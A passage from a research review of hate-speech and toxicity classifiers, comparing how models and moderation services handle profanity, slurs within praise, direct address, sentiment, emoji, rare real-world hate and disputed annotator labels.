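| REACT posts | Perspective | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, profane | 60% | 81% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
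| Hateful, not profane | 13% | 57% | 58% | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Not hateful, profane | 95% | 92% | 77% | 88% | 77% | 83% |
| Not hateful, not profane | 100% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

Every model caught fewer hateful posts when they contained no profanity. The gap was 16 to 24 points for the language models and 47 points for Perspective. Llama Guard 3 no longer stood out, since it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless profane posts, compared with 8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

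The REACT results also complicate the finding about model size. Qwen 3 14B was less accurate than Qwen 3 8B on harmless profane posts, but the order reversed when Ye and colleagues put a few labelled examples in the prompt (88% for the larger model and 72% for the smaller). The labels for these posts are also less certain, since pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of them, compared with 92% to 96% in the other cells.

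### Friendly sentences with slurs

A slur expresses contempt for a group by itself, unlike profanity, which can be harmless in almost any setting. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether kind words can outweigh a slur. They built about 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 group names (some of them slurs), a phrase about the group and, in most cases, a further remark. Most sentences were hateful, but 318,750 were positive, such as "All [group] are great people", and 60,000 were neutral.

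They ran seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each system gave a score from 0 to 1. The figures below are average scores, not shares of sentences flagged.

Positive sentences without slurs scored below 0.02 on average on five of the systems, and about 0.1 on Mistral's moderation service and Perspective. Some group names raised the scores sharply. Perspective gave positive sentences about "stupid people" an average score of 0.60, and Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored the same praise 0.03.

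The systems scored positive sentences containing slurs against black people very differently. These sentences averaged between 0.86 and 1.00 on Claude, but between 0.02 and 0.14 on OpenAI's moderation service. On Claude, adding a slur to a positive sentence raised the average score from near 0 to near 1. Every system, including OpenAI's, averaged at least 0.81 on hateful sentences containing the most severe slur against black people, so OpenAI's low scores on positive sentences weren't simply a failure to recognise slurs. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags anything above about 0.40, so it usually wouldn't flag a slur surrounded by praise.

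The score also depends on the kind of insult. Across all seven systems, positive sentences averaged 0.62 with the most severe slur against black people and 0.53 with an antisemitic slur, but less than 0.04 with "commies".

Prompt wording probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the language models. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model gave very similar answers to all ten.

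It is less clear which system is right. Fasching and Lelkes treat praise containing a slur as implicit hate, but a member of the targeted group might use the same sentence with pride, and HateCheck labels reclaimed slurs as non-hateful. Replacing a hateful phrase with praise also changes the sentence's claim as well as its tone. OpenAI's low scores could therefore be a correct response to the new claim or a mistaken response to the positive tone.

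### Pronouns, adjectives and emoji

Changing a single pronoun can change a classifier's decision. Yue and Vance (2026) report in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that Claude Haiku 5.5 called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Both versions are friendly, so negative emotion can't be the cause.

The same pattern appears in a set of 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. This test compares different comments, and those that address someone directly may well be ruder, so Yue and Vance also rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments. Before the rewriting, Haiku's flags produced a false rise in toxicity deeper in reply threads,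 where people address each other more often. The rewriting removed two-thirds of that rise.

Haiku also flagged too many comments with "you" on Reddit and Gab when the question matched those datasets' own labels, which include hate speech. This suggests that models may flag HateCheck posts such as "You make me sick" partly for their direct address, as well as for their anger or abuse.

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, came closer to testing sentiment. They added a sentence of the form "They are [adjective]" to random tweets, using 100 adjectives for each level of sentiment, and scored the results with a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 1.8 million news comments. The table shows how much each addition raised the average score, in points out of 100.

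| Adjective or noun added | Toxicity | Insult | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | +22 | +17 | +1 |
| Negative | +12 | +10 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profane | +27 | +16 | +3 |

"I saw these people" had a toxicity score of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful" left it unchanged. Negative wording affects this classifier's toxicity score but hardly affects its identity-attack score, which is the closer match to hate speech. A test that used only the toxicity score would greatly overstate how much sentiment matters for hate detection in this classifier.

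The higher toxicity scores aren't necessarily mistakes, because the additions can change the correct label. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that "They are terrible" is harmless after a remark about computers but toxic after one about immigrants.

Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore also tested how the classifier responds when the adjective describes a named group. A neural network represents each text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over 50 sentences of one type, such as "Muslims are [positive adjective]". Then, for each of 1,000 tweets, they calculated whether moving the tweet's numbers slightly towards that average would raise its toxicity score.

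Negative adjectives raised the score when they described "these people", but no adjectives raised it when they described "these things". Even very positive adjectives tended to raise it when they described gay people, black people or Muslims, while even very negative ones did not when they described disabled people. The effect of sentiment in this classifier depends on whom the words describe, and some group names outweigh it altogether.

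Emoji can change the tone of a sentence without changing its words. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) added cheerful emoji to plainly hateful statements, such as raised hands after "I find all [group] disgusting". Perspective's identity-attack score flagged 93% of these statements both with and without the emoji. A classifier that relied heavily on overall mood should have flagged fewer with the emoji, although the words are so hostile that an emoji may not change the mood much.

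Kirk and colleagues also tested neutral statements such as "My new manager is a woman". Perspective flagged 65% of these without emoji and 53% of similar statements with positive emoji. All of the statements are harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. The lower rate suggests that positive emotion may help a little, but there were only about 60 statements without emoji, so the gap could be chance. The group's name seems to matter much more, since Perspective flagged over half of the statements even with a positive emoji.

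Perspective flagged 73% of the statements with a negative emoji, such as a face being sick. Kirk and colleagues count these statements as hateful because the emoji expresses disgust at the manager for being a woman. Testing whether anger causes false alarms requires statements in which the anger is aimed at something other than the group.

### Testing emotion by itself

These experiments show that group names, profanity and the word "you" can each change a classifier's decision, and that slurs can greatly change its score. None of them tests whether a hate classifier changes its decision when a harmless post is made angrier or sadder but its target, quoted words and correct label stay the same. Kirk and colleagues' emoji edits come closest, but those that keep a post's label fixed test only positive emotion.

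Researchers have built some of the necessary tools for other purposes. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) uses edits that reverse a political post's sentiment but keep its topic, informal style and context. Models have to identify the new sentiment, but not whether the post is hateful.

Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, had the small language model Phi-3 rewrite hateful and toxic comments in formal, casual, inspirational and humorous tones. According to an automatic emotion detector, the main emotion changed in 57% to 76% of the comments, depending on the tone and dataset. But they assumed that the rewritten comments kept their meaning. If an inspirational version of a hateful comment is no longer hateful, a classifier should change its decision.

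Human checks are therefore essential. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) used a language model to rewrite posts, aiming to remove toxic wording while preserving emotional tone. Annotators accepted 482 rewrites unchanged, fewer than a third of the usable ones, and corrected another 1,085. They discarded 2,856 more posts as too toxic.

A direct test could start with a calm post such as "He said 'immigrants are vermin' at the meeting, and I told him I disagreed." An angry version could add "and I was absolutely furious with him", and a happy one "and I was so glad when everyone walked out." All three repeat the same insult and reject it, and none contains a swear word or addresses the reader. If a classifier flagged the angry version much more often than the other two across many such sets, anger would be the likely cause. A fourth version with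 an unemotional ending of similar length would show whether the extra words alone made a difference.

People who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm that every version is harmless and that the emotions differ. Some sets should start with an angry post and make it calmer, because edits can leave traces of the original. In Wang and Song's film reviews, all four models misread 6.8% of the negative reviews that people had rewritten as positive, often citing leftover criticism or sarcasm. The test would also need hateful posts in calm, angry and cheerful versions, to check whether classifiers miss hate when the tone is friendly.

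The target of the anger should vary separately. The writer could condemn the remark by the man at the meeting in both versions, but be furious with him in one and with the broken microphone in the other. This would show whether anger affects the classifier by itself or only when it is aimed at a person.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a classifier flags only the angry version of 10% of posts and only the calm version of 5%. Reliably detecting this 5-point difference would take nearly 500 independent pairs, so near-copies of a few templates would not be enough.

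## Audits of moderation services on friendly-sounding hate and real posts

GPT-HateCheck contains only three hateful posts with a positive emotion, so evidence about friendly-sounding hate has to come from other data. Some of it comes from audits, in which researchers send large numbers of labelled posts to commercial moderation services and count the errors. Failing to flag a friendly but demeaning post is an error only if the post is hate speech, and researchers disagree about whether such posts are.

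### Benevolent sexism and positive stereotypes

In the 1990s the psychologists Glick and Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, which openly disparages women, from benevolent sexism, which presents them as pure and in need of men's protection. The benevolent kind implies that women are weak and less competent. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), benevolent attitudes feel positive to the people who hold them, but those people also tend to hold hostile ones. A friendly tone is therefore weak evidence that a writer respects women.

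Stereotypes about any group can mix praise with contempt. Jin and colleagues scored the stereotypes in GPT-HateCheck on warmth and competence, two scales from social psychology, and a remark can be high on one and low on the other. The invented post about women who "always make the tea" is warm, but it credits women with no skill that a committee needs. A remark that Asians are brilliant at maths but have no feelings is high on competence and low on warmth.

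Some researchers would treat the tea post as a milder form of the same discrimination as hate speech. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, places subtle sexist remarks, gender stereotypes and outright hate speech on a single spectrum of discrimination. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, define hate speech as discrimination through language, which works to deny people equal opportunities and rights. A compliment that keeps women making the tea could meet that definition even if it isn't hostile.

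Others separate sexism from hate. In *Divided by discipline?*, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) reviewed 48 studies that measured sexism or misogyny and found no agreed definition of either. They cite the philosopher Richardson-Self, who argues that sexist speech can oppress women without overt violence, whereas misogynistic speech often shares key features with hate speech. On this view, the tea post is sexist but not hateful. Dutta and colleagues also complain that researchers have mostly studied sexism as a branch of hate speech and so neglected its non-hostile forms. A platform could take benevolent sexism seriously without calling it hate speech, for example by having a separate rule for it.

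The disagreement is about whether hate speech requires hostility or only a demeaning message. The definition changes the error counts, because a service that ignores the tea post makes an error only if a demeaning message is enough. A service that tried to catch such posts would also risk flagging ordinary compliments. Jin and colleagues mention an older classifier that labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist.

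Hate in neutral wording is less controversial. One machine-written statement in ToxiGen claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. It contains no slur and doesn't name a race, but few people would deny that it is racist. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,530 comments that spread hate through false claims, such as the claim that a country released Covid on purpose. Another comment begins "It's not love, it's a plan" and accuses a religious group of using relationships to change people. The study tested whether language models could explain these comments, not whether they could detect them, so it reports no detection error rates.

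### Error rates of five services

Hartmann and colleagues audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as Perspective. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results describe the services as they were then. Of the four datasets they used, Civil Comments (comments on news sites) and HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab) contain mostly open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate, written by people in SBIC and by a language model in ToxiGen.

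Each entry below gives the false positive rate, then the share of hateful or toxic posts that the service missed.

| Dataset | Amazon | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (mostly open) | 8% / 8% | 58% / 2% | 17% / 26% | 20% / 28% | 3% / 21% |
| HateXplain (mostly open) | 44% / 20% | 77% / 4% | 41% / 9% | 61% / 10% | 42% / 21% |
| SBIC (more implicit) | 13% / 25% | 50% / 22% | 9% / 53% | 32% / 42% | 22% / 55% |
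| ToxiGen (more implicit) | 7% / 52% | 39% / 36% | 6% / 33% | 16% / 64% | 1% / 75% |

The 33% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Hartmann and colleagues also report an accuracy of 70.3% for OpenAI on this dataset, half of which is toxic. With a false positive rate of 5.6%, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

Every service missed a larger share of hate in the two more implicit datasets than in the other two. Perspective had the largest gap, missing 21% of the toxic news comments but 75% of the toxic ToxiGen statements. A classifier would produce this pattern if it relied on hostile wording, relied on slurs, or had never seen similar posts in training.

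Perspective's threshold explains part of its poor result. When one toxic and one harmless ToxiGen statement were picked at random, Perspective scored the toxic one higher about 83% of the time. Its scores therefore separate implicit hate from harmless text fairly well, but most of the toxic statements scored below the threshold. Since Perspective flagged only 1% of the harmless statements, a lower threshold would have caught more hate with a modest increase in false positives.

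Google's service, by contrast, flagged more than half of the harmless news comments and three-quarters of the harmless HateXplain posts. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Its false positive rate was also extremely high for statements about disability. The service scores texts for topics such as "Health" and "Religion & belief" as well as for insults and toxicity. If the comparison included those topic scores, they could explain why so many harmless statements about these two groups were flagged.

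The services also gave fairly high scores to some cheerful sentences. "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the five services and "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40, compared with 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun" and 0.24 for "Being Latinx is fun". These sentences differ only in the group they name, and none averaged close to zero despite the positive wording.

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues provides little evidence about benevolent sexism because it does not report results for sexist compliments separately. The services generally separated hateful from harmless posts better when the posts were about women than when they were about most other groups, but good results on open abuse of women could hide poor results on these compliments.

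### Positive words in missed posts

To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of a text's words and records how the score changes. It then calculates each word's average effect on the score.

SHAP shows that the score tends to rise when a word such as "lucky" is hidden, but not why. The reason could be the word's pleasant tone, its rarity in hateful training posts or the odd sentence that remains without it. SHAP therefore cannot prove that a friendly tone led a service to classify a hateful post as harmless. Hartmann and colleagues also ran SHAP only on posts that the services had misclassified. The same positive words might lower the scores of hateful posts that the services correctly flagged, but not by enough to change the classification.

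Some results suggest that positive wording contributes to misses. On ToxiGen, "lucky" was among the five words that contributed most to misses by OpenAI, Google and Perspective. "Brave" was on Amazon's list, while "protect" and "greatest" were on Perspective's. But the lists also include "steel", "chapter", "between" and fragments such as "unce", which have no obvious tone. On HateXplain, most of the words behind the misses were also neutral, such as "corner", "door" and "season".

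Two of the researchers then read 1,086 missed posts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, about 5% of the total, and sorted them by the likely reason for the miss. The last column below combines the results for the five services, weighted by the number of posts examined for each.

| Type of missed post | Range across services | All services |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate, such as stereotypes and sarcasm | 19–28% | 23% |
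| Hate that resembles a neutral description | 15–22% | 19% |
| Unusual or indirect name for the group | 8–15% | 11% |
| Positive words or phrases | 4–9% | 7% |
| Not hateful, in the researchers' view | 7–12% | 11% |
| Unclear | 12–18% | 15% |

In their text, Hartmann and colleagues round these results to about 20% for implicit hate and 10% for positive terms. Either way, positive wording accounts for a small share of the misses, and hate in neutral or indirect wording is a much bigger problem for these services.

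The 7% could be too low, because each post seems to have received only one code, and a stereotype phrased as praise might have been coded as implicit hate rather than as a post with positive words. The codes are also partly subjective. When both researchers coded the same misses, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.59), even after excluding posts that either of them found unclear. They also looked at the SHAP results while coding, so their judgments do not independently confirm those results.

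They sorted 928 false alarms in the same way. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of them, depending on the service. Neutral statements that mention a group made up 6% to 27%, and descriptions of hateful or political topics made up 9% to 35%. These shares depend heavily on the datasets, since ToxiGen contains thousands of harmless statements about minority groups. A forum where people argue about racism would probably produce more false alarms on counter-speech.

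### A representative day on Twitter

All four datasets in the audit contain far more hate than an ordinary social network does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead samples from nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, about 375 million. It uses random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93% of them.

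On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 0.4% in the English sample and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

Tonneau and colleagues measured detection by average precision. They ranked the tweets from highest score to lowest, calculated the share of tweets that were hateful down to and including each hateful tweet, and averaged those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the same as the share of all tweets that are hateful. The table shows the English results, using Perspective's identity-attack score.

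| Model | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Representative day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 88.5% | 4.6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 36.1% | 87.4% | 3.5% |
| Best open-source classifier | 38.2% | 82.2% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |

Across all models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the representative day.

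Much of this drop comes from the rarity of hate rather than from harder posts. About 69% of HateCheck's English posts are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 69% there, but only 0.4% on the English tweets. Perspective's 10.1% is about 25 times better than chance but still poor for a moderator, who has to work with real posts, few of which are hateful.

Some of the missed tweets may be ones that the classifiers' developers never meant to catch, because definitions of hate differ. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups as hate speech, including "Greens are vermin", while HateCheck does not list political views as a protected characteristic. Political hate was among the most common kinds in English and made up 66% of hate in German. It was over-represented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples.

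False alarms matter most in practice among the highest-scoring tweets. In the top 50 of each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. In the English sample, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to swear words and other vocabulary that offensive tweets share with hateful ones. Many high-scoring neutral tweets mentioned someone else's hate speech. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

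Both findings match the controlled tests, in which profanity and quoted insults caused many false alarms. The tweets have no emotion labels, so the findings don't show whether anger causes additional false alarms.

HateDay can't show how often classifiers miss benevolent sexism either. Under its guidelines, a tweet is hateful only if it promotes violence or contains a direct attack, abuse or threat, so annotators would probably have labelled the tea post neutral, and a classifier that ignored it would have counted as correct. Gender-based hate was over-represented among the misses in 7 of the 12 samples, but given these guidelines, most of it was probably openly hostile.

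Human review could catch more hate. If moderators read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. But to find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English means 5.1 million a day.

The results are based on few hateful tweets, about 80 in the English sample, and on models from August 2024. Newer models may do better, but high scores on HateCheck would not show that they do.

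### Language models on news comments

Newer models can also raise more false alarms than older ones, at least for toxicity. In an October 2026 study of the word "you", Yue and Vance compared flags from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the human labels in Civil Comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which made 7.6% of comments toxic. The last column shows the share of flags that are correct, which follows from their other figures.

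| Labeller | Comments flagged | Toxic comments caught | False positive rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 65% | 18.8% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% | 75% | 23.2% | 21% |
| Haiku, limited to 7.5% of comments | 7.5% | 37% | 5.2% | 37% |
| Sonnet, limited to 7.5% of comments | 7.5% | 38% | 5.0% | 38% |
| Detoxify | 4% | 35% | 1.2% | 70% |
| One human rater | 10% | 60% | 6.5% | about 40% |

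Detoxify is a small open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw. The last row compares one randomly chosen human rater per comment with the majority of that comment's other raters. For the two limited rows, the models rated each comment from 0 to 100, and only the highest-rated comments counted as flagged.

Sonnet flagged almost one in four non-toxic comments, nearly 20 times Detoxify's rate, but it also caught twice as many toxic ones. Much of the difference therefore comes from how readily each labeller flags a comment. When Haiku and Sonnet were limited to flagging as many comments as the human raters did, their false positive rates fell to about 5%, and they caught little more toxicity than Detoxify.

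The false alarms include clear-cut comments as well as borderline ones on which people disagree. No rater had reported toxicity, an insult or any other kind of abuse in 73% of the non-toxic comments. Among these, Haiku flagged 43% of the comments that used "you" or a related word at least four times.

Hartmann and colleagues suggest that services might make fewer errors if they saw more context, such as the rest of a conversation, but Haiku's false positive rate on replies rose to 27.5% when Yue and Vance also showed it the comment that each reply was answering.

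These false positive rates are for toxicity, not hate speech. The study also has no emotion labels, so it can't show whether anger adds to the false positives.

### How many flagged posts would be hateful

When hate is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The accuracies by emotion on GPT-HateCheck make it possible to estimate how many, and how much of the problem comes from negative posts. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

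- A forum has 10,000 posts, of which 1% (100) are hateful. This is higher than HateDay's average of 0.7%.
- Of the 9,900 harmless posts, 36% are negative. This is roughly the share of negative posts that Hill found on football forums.
- All other harmless posts are positive. In reality, many would be neutral.
- Each model flags posts at the same rates as on GPT-HateCheck, and all the hateful posts are negative.

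HateBERT flags 68% of the 3,564 harmless negative posts, or about 2,424. It flags 9% of the 6,336 harmless positive posts, or about 570, and 77 of the 100 hateful posts. Only 77 of its 3,071 flags, or 2.5%, are correct.

| Model | Harmless negative posts flagged | Harmless positive posts flagged | Hateful posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 2,424 | 570 | 77 | 2.5% |
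| ToxDect-roberta | 1,853 | 950 | 58 | 2.0% |
| Perspective | 606 | 317 | 79 | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 535 | 380 | 87 | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 214 | 127 | 92 | 21% |

Even for the best model, about four in five flagged posts are harmless. But on GPT-HateCheck, where two-thirds of the posts are hateful, 97% of that model's flags are correct.

If each model flagged harmless negative posts no more often than harmless positive ones, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 2.5% to 8% for HateBERT and from 21% to 32% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Moderators would have about 2,100 fewer HateBERT false alarms to review, but most flagged posts would still be harmless.

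The share of flags that are correct depends more on how rare hate is than on how negative the forum is. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it would be 17% if 60% of the harmless posts were negative instead of 36%. The figure would drop to about 10% if 0.4% of posts were hateful, as in HateDay's English sample.

The last assumption is the weakest. GPT-HateCheck's harmless posts are designed to resemble hate, but most posts on a real forum don't, so a classifier should flag a smaller share of the harmless posts there. However, real hate can be harder to recognise than the hate GPT-3.5 wrote.

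HateDay offers a rough check on the estimate that 21% of the posts Llama Guard 3 8B flags are hateful. If moderators who read the top 1% of tweets find 20% to 40% of the hate, and 0.7% of tweets are hateful, then 14% to 28% of the tweets they read are hateful, which is close to that estimate. But Llama Guard is also estimated to catch 92% of the hate by flagging only 4% of posts, whereas the best models on HateDay had to flag at least 10% of tweets to catch 80%. HateDay didn't test Llama Guard, so the comparison can't show whether it would do better than those models on real tweets.

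The share of toxic comments can also change which service looks best. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon was more accurate than Perspective on news comments, 92% to 88%, because half of them were toxic. If only 1% were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, 11% of Amazon's flags would be correct, compared with 19% of Perspective's. Amazon would catch 92 of every 100 toxic comments and Perspective 79, but Amazon would wrongly flag more than twice as many harmless ones.

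## Ambiguous emotion and disputed labels

When Hartmann and colleagues reread posts that moderation services had missed, they judged that about 11% weren't hateful. Error rates are calculated as if every label were correct, and breaking them down by emotion also means assuming that each post has one emotion with a clear polarity. People call posts that don't fit these assumptions "ambiguous", but the word covers three different problems.

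### What makes a post ambiguous

Some emotions are neither positive nor negative. "I can't believe they made a Muslim woman head of the school" expresses surprise, but the writer could be delighted or appalled. A classifier that relies on polarity can't use the surprise to classify the sentence, and even a careful reader might guess wrong.

Other posts express no clear emotion. "The new mosque opens on Friday" is harmless and "Immigrants are less intelligent than we are" is hateful, but both read as flat statements. A classifier that relies on hostile tone to detect hate would miss the claim about immigrants, and one that relies on mentions of groups might flag the sentence about the mosque.

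A post is also ambiguous if people disagree about whether it is hateful, even when its emotion is obvious. Suppose two annotators label a furious post about a religion hateful and a third labels it fair criticism. The majority label is "hateful", so a classifier that labels the post "not hateful" counts as wrong. Measured accuracy falls on such posts even if the classifier labels them as well as a person would.

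GPT-HateCheck mostly tests the effect of missing emotion, because its "ambiguous" posts are apparently those with no detected emotion and it has no record of disagreement over labels.

### Surprise and mixed feelings

In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) tested how well an emotion predicts whether a text is positive or negative. They used tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish, labelled separately for emotion and overall sentiment. For each emotion, they measured how well sentiment separates the tweets that express it from those that don't, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. Joy scored 0.88, sadness 0.68, anger 0.65 and disgust 0.59, but surprise scored only 0.08. Surprise therefore barely predicts polarity, which supports Demszky and colleagues' decision to keep it out of the positive and negative groups in GoEmotions.

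A text can express anger and still be positive overall, because it can express opposite feelings at once. Öhman and Mohammad give the example "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home".

In an analysis of the raw GoEmotions ratings, 16.3% of the judgments that named more than one emotion combined a positive emotion with a negative one. Raters usually chose only one emotion, so these mixed judgments make up 3.8% of all judgments that named any emotion. If raters had combined emotions at random, about 40% of the judgments naming more than one would have been mixed, so the division into positive and negative mostly holds.

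Mixed judgments were more common for long comments (6.0% in the longest fifth) than for short ones (1.1% in the shortest fifth). They were also fairly common for emotions that often appear in counter-speech. Among judgments with several emotions, a positive emotion appeared in 33% of those that included sadness, 28% of those that included disapproval and 19% of those that included anger.

The usual way of combining ratings hides most of these cases. GoEmotions keeps an emotion label only if at least two raters chose it, and under that rule only 2.7% of the comments labeled with an emotion have both a positive and a negative one.

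To find out what a single polarity loses, Öhman and Mohammad predicted each tweet's polarity from its emotion labels alone. One method learned how positive or negative each emotion usually is, then averaged the emotions in a tweet. Among tweets that were clearly positive or negative overall, it got the polarity wrong for 34% of those with opposing emotions and 3% of the others. Tweets with opposing emotions made up only 9% of this group but 55% of the errors. Learning a separate polarity for each exact combination of emotions gave nearly the same result. Doing better would probably require using the tweets' text.

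Many tweets with opposing emotions have no single polarity. Annotators rated 38% of all such tweets neutral or mixed overall, compared with 16% of other tweets.

GPT-4o's labels on GPT-HateCheck have the same weakness, because the model could name only one emotion per post. If a post mixed pride with anger, the model's choice between them would determine the post's polarity.

Mixed posts are probably too rare to change the main results. Most GPT-HateCheck posts are short, and short comments had the fewest mixed judgments in GoEmotions. However, counter-speech may be more mixed than ordinary Reddit comments. If GPT-4o sorted mixed posts more or less at random, the positive and negative groups would be more alike, and the true gap in HateBERT's accuracy between them would be larger than the measured one.

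Individual words have the same problem. Öhman and Mohammad asked students to label 50 words as positive, negative, both or neither, first alone and later in sentences. Students changed their own labels in 57% of cases, compared with 20% for control words whose sentences were meant to preserve the original feeling. The researchers chose words likely to depend on context, so the rate for ordinary vocabulary should be lower. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about sentiment tools that rely on word lists.

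### Warmth, competence and mild stereotypes

A post can have a clear polarity and still be hard to classify because it is mild. Jin and colleagues investigated this with their warmth and competence scores for the posts in GPT-HateCheck. For each post, a language model estimated whether the text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on four statements. Two were that the message expresses warmth or coldness towards the group, and two were that it presents the group as competent or incompetent. The warmth score is

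warmth = P(supports "warmth") + P(contradicts "coldness") − P(contradicts "warmth") − P(supports "coldness")

where P is the model's estimated probability. The score runs from −2 to 2, and the competence score works the same way. An obscene attack on immigrants and their cultures scored about −2 on both scales. A post that called women too irrational to make good decisions scored 0 for warmth and −1 for competence.

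Jin and colleagues then plotted the posts by their two scores and used an algorithm to group them into ten clusters. Perspective was more accurate on clusters whose centres were farther from the point where both scores are zero, and the other four models showed a similar trend. Jin and colleagues conclude that classifiers perform well on intense stereotypes but poorly on mild ones. This could help explain why they detect some hateful posts but miss others of the same polarity.

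However, distance from zero is a poor measure of intensity. The language model's probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, so the scores bunch around whole numbers. A warmth score of −2 means that the model assigned a probability near 1 both to the post expressing coldness and to it contradicting warmth, not that the post is twice as cold as one that scores −1. The trend may partly show that posts whose attitude one language model classifies with high confidence are also easy for other models to classify.

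A post can also score zero because opposites cancel out. If the model classifies a post as supporting both "warmth" and "coldness", the formula adds 1 and subtracts 1. Counter-speech that defends a group while quoting an insult could easily get this score, so some errors near zero may involve quotations rather than mild stereotypes. Jin and colleagues measured each cluster's accuracy on hateful and harmless posts combined, so their results don't show whether the errors near zero are mostly false alarms or missed hate.

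### Unanimous and disputed posts in HateXplain

HateXplain includes three annotators' separate labels for each post (hateful, offensive or normal), so it shows how often people agree, which warmth and emotion scores don't measure. All three annotators agreed on 9,845 of the 20,148 posts, or 49%. Two of the three agreed on another 47%, and all three chose different labels for the remaining 5%.

*More Than a Model* (2025) compared classifiers trained on the unanimous posts with those trained on all posts that had a majority label. The best classifier was ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Its F1, weighted by how common each of the three labels was, was 0.8165 with unanimous labels and 0.6894 with majority labels. A random sample of majority-labelled posts the same size as the unanimous set also gave about 0.69, so the number of posts doesn't explain the difference.

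*More Than a Model* attributes the drop to noisy training labels. But each version of ALBERT was tested on the same kind of posts it was trained on, so the version trained on majority labels had a harder test set, in which about half the posts were disputed. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 81% for the version trained and tested on unanimous posts. If it was also 81% accurate on the unanimous half of its test set, an accuracy of about 56% on the disputed half would explain the whole difference, even if the noisy training labels did no harm.

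Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT on HateXplain's majority labels, including those of disputed posts. Its accuracy was 80% on unanimous test posts and 58% on disputed ones. Overall accuracy was 69%, the same as ALBERT's. Training on disputed posts seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly on unanimous ones, since BERT was almost as accurate on them as the ALBERT model trained only on unanimous posts. These are different models evaluated on different test sets, so a firmer conclusion would require training one model both ways and testing both versions on the same posts.

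Other evidence also suggests that disputed labels are useful for training. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) examined offensive tweets labelled by five annotators each. It found that tweets with low agreement still helped classifiers learn and that their labels were not random, although these tweets were much harder to classify. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports that F1 on the same dataset fell from about 0.91 when all five annotators agreed to 0.62 when only three did.

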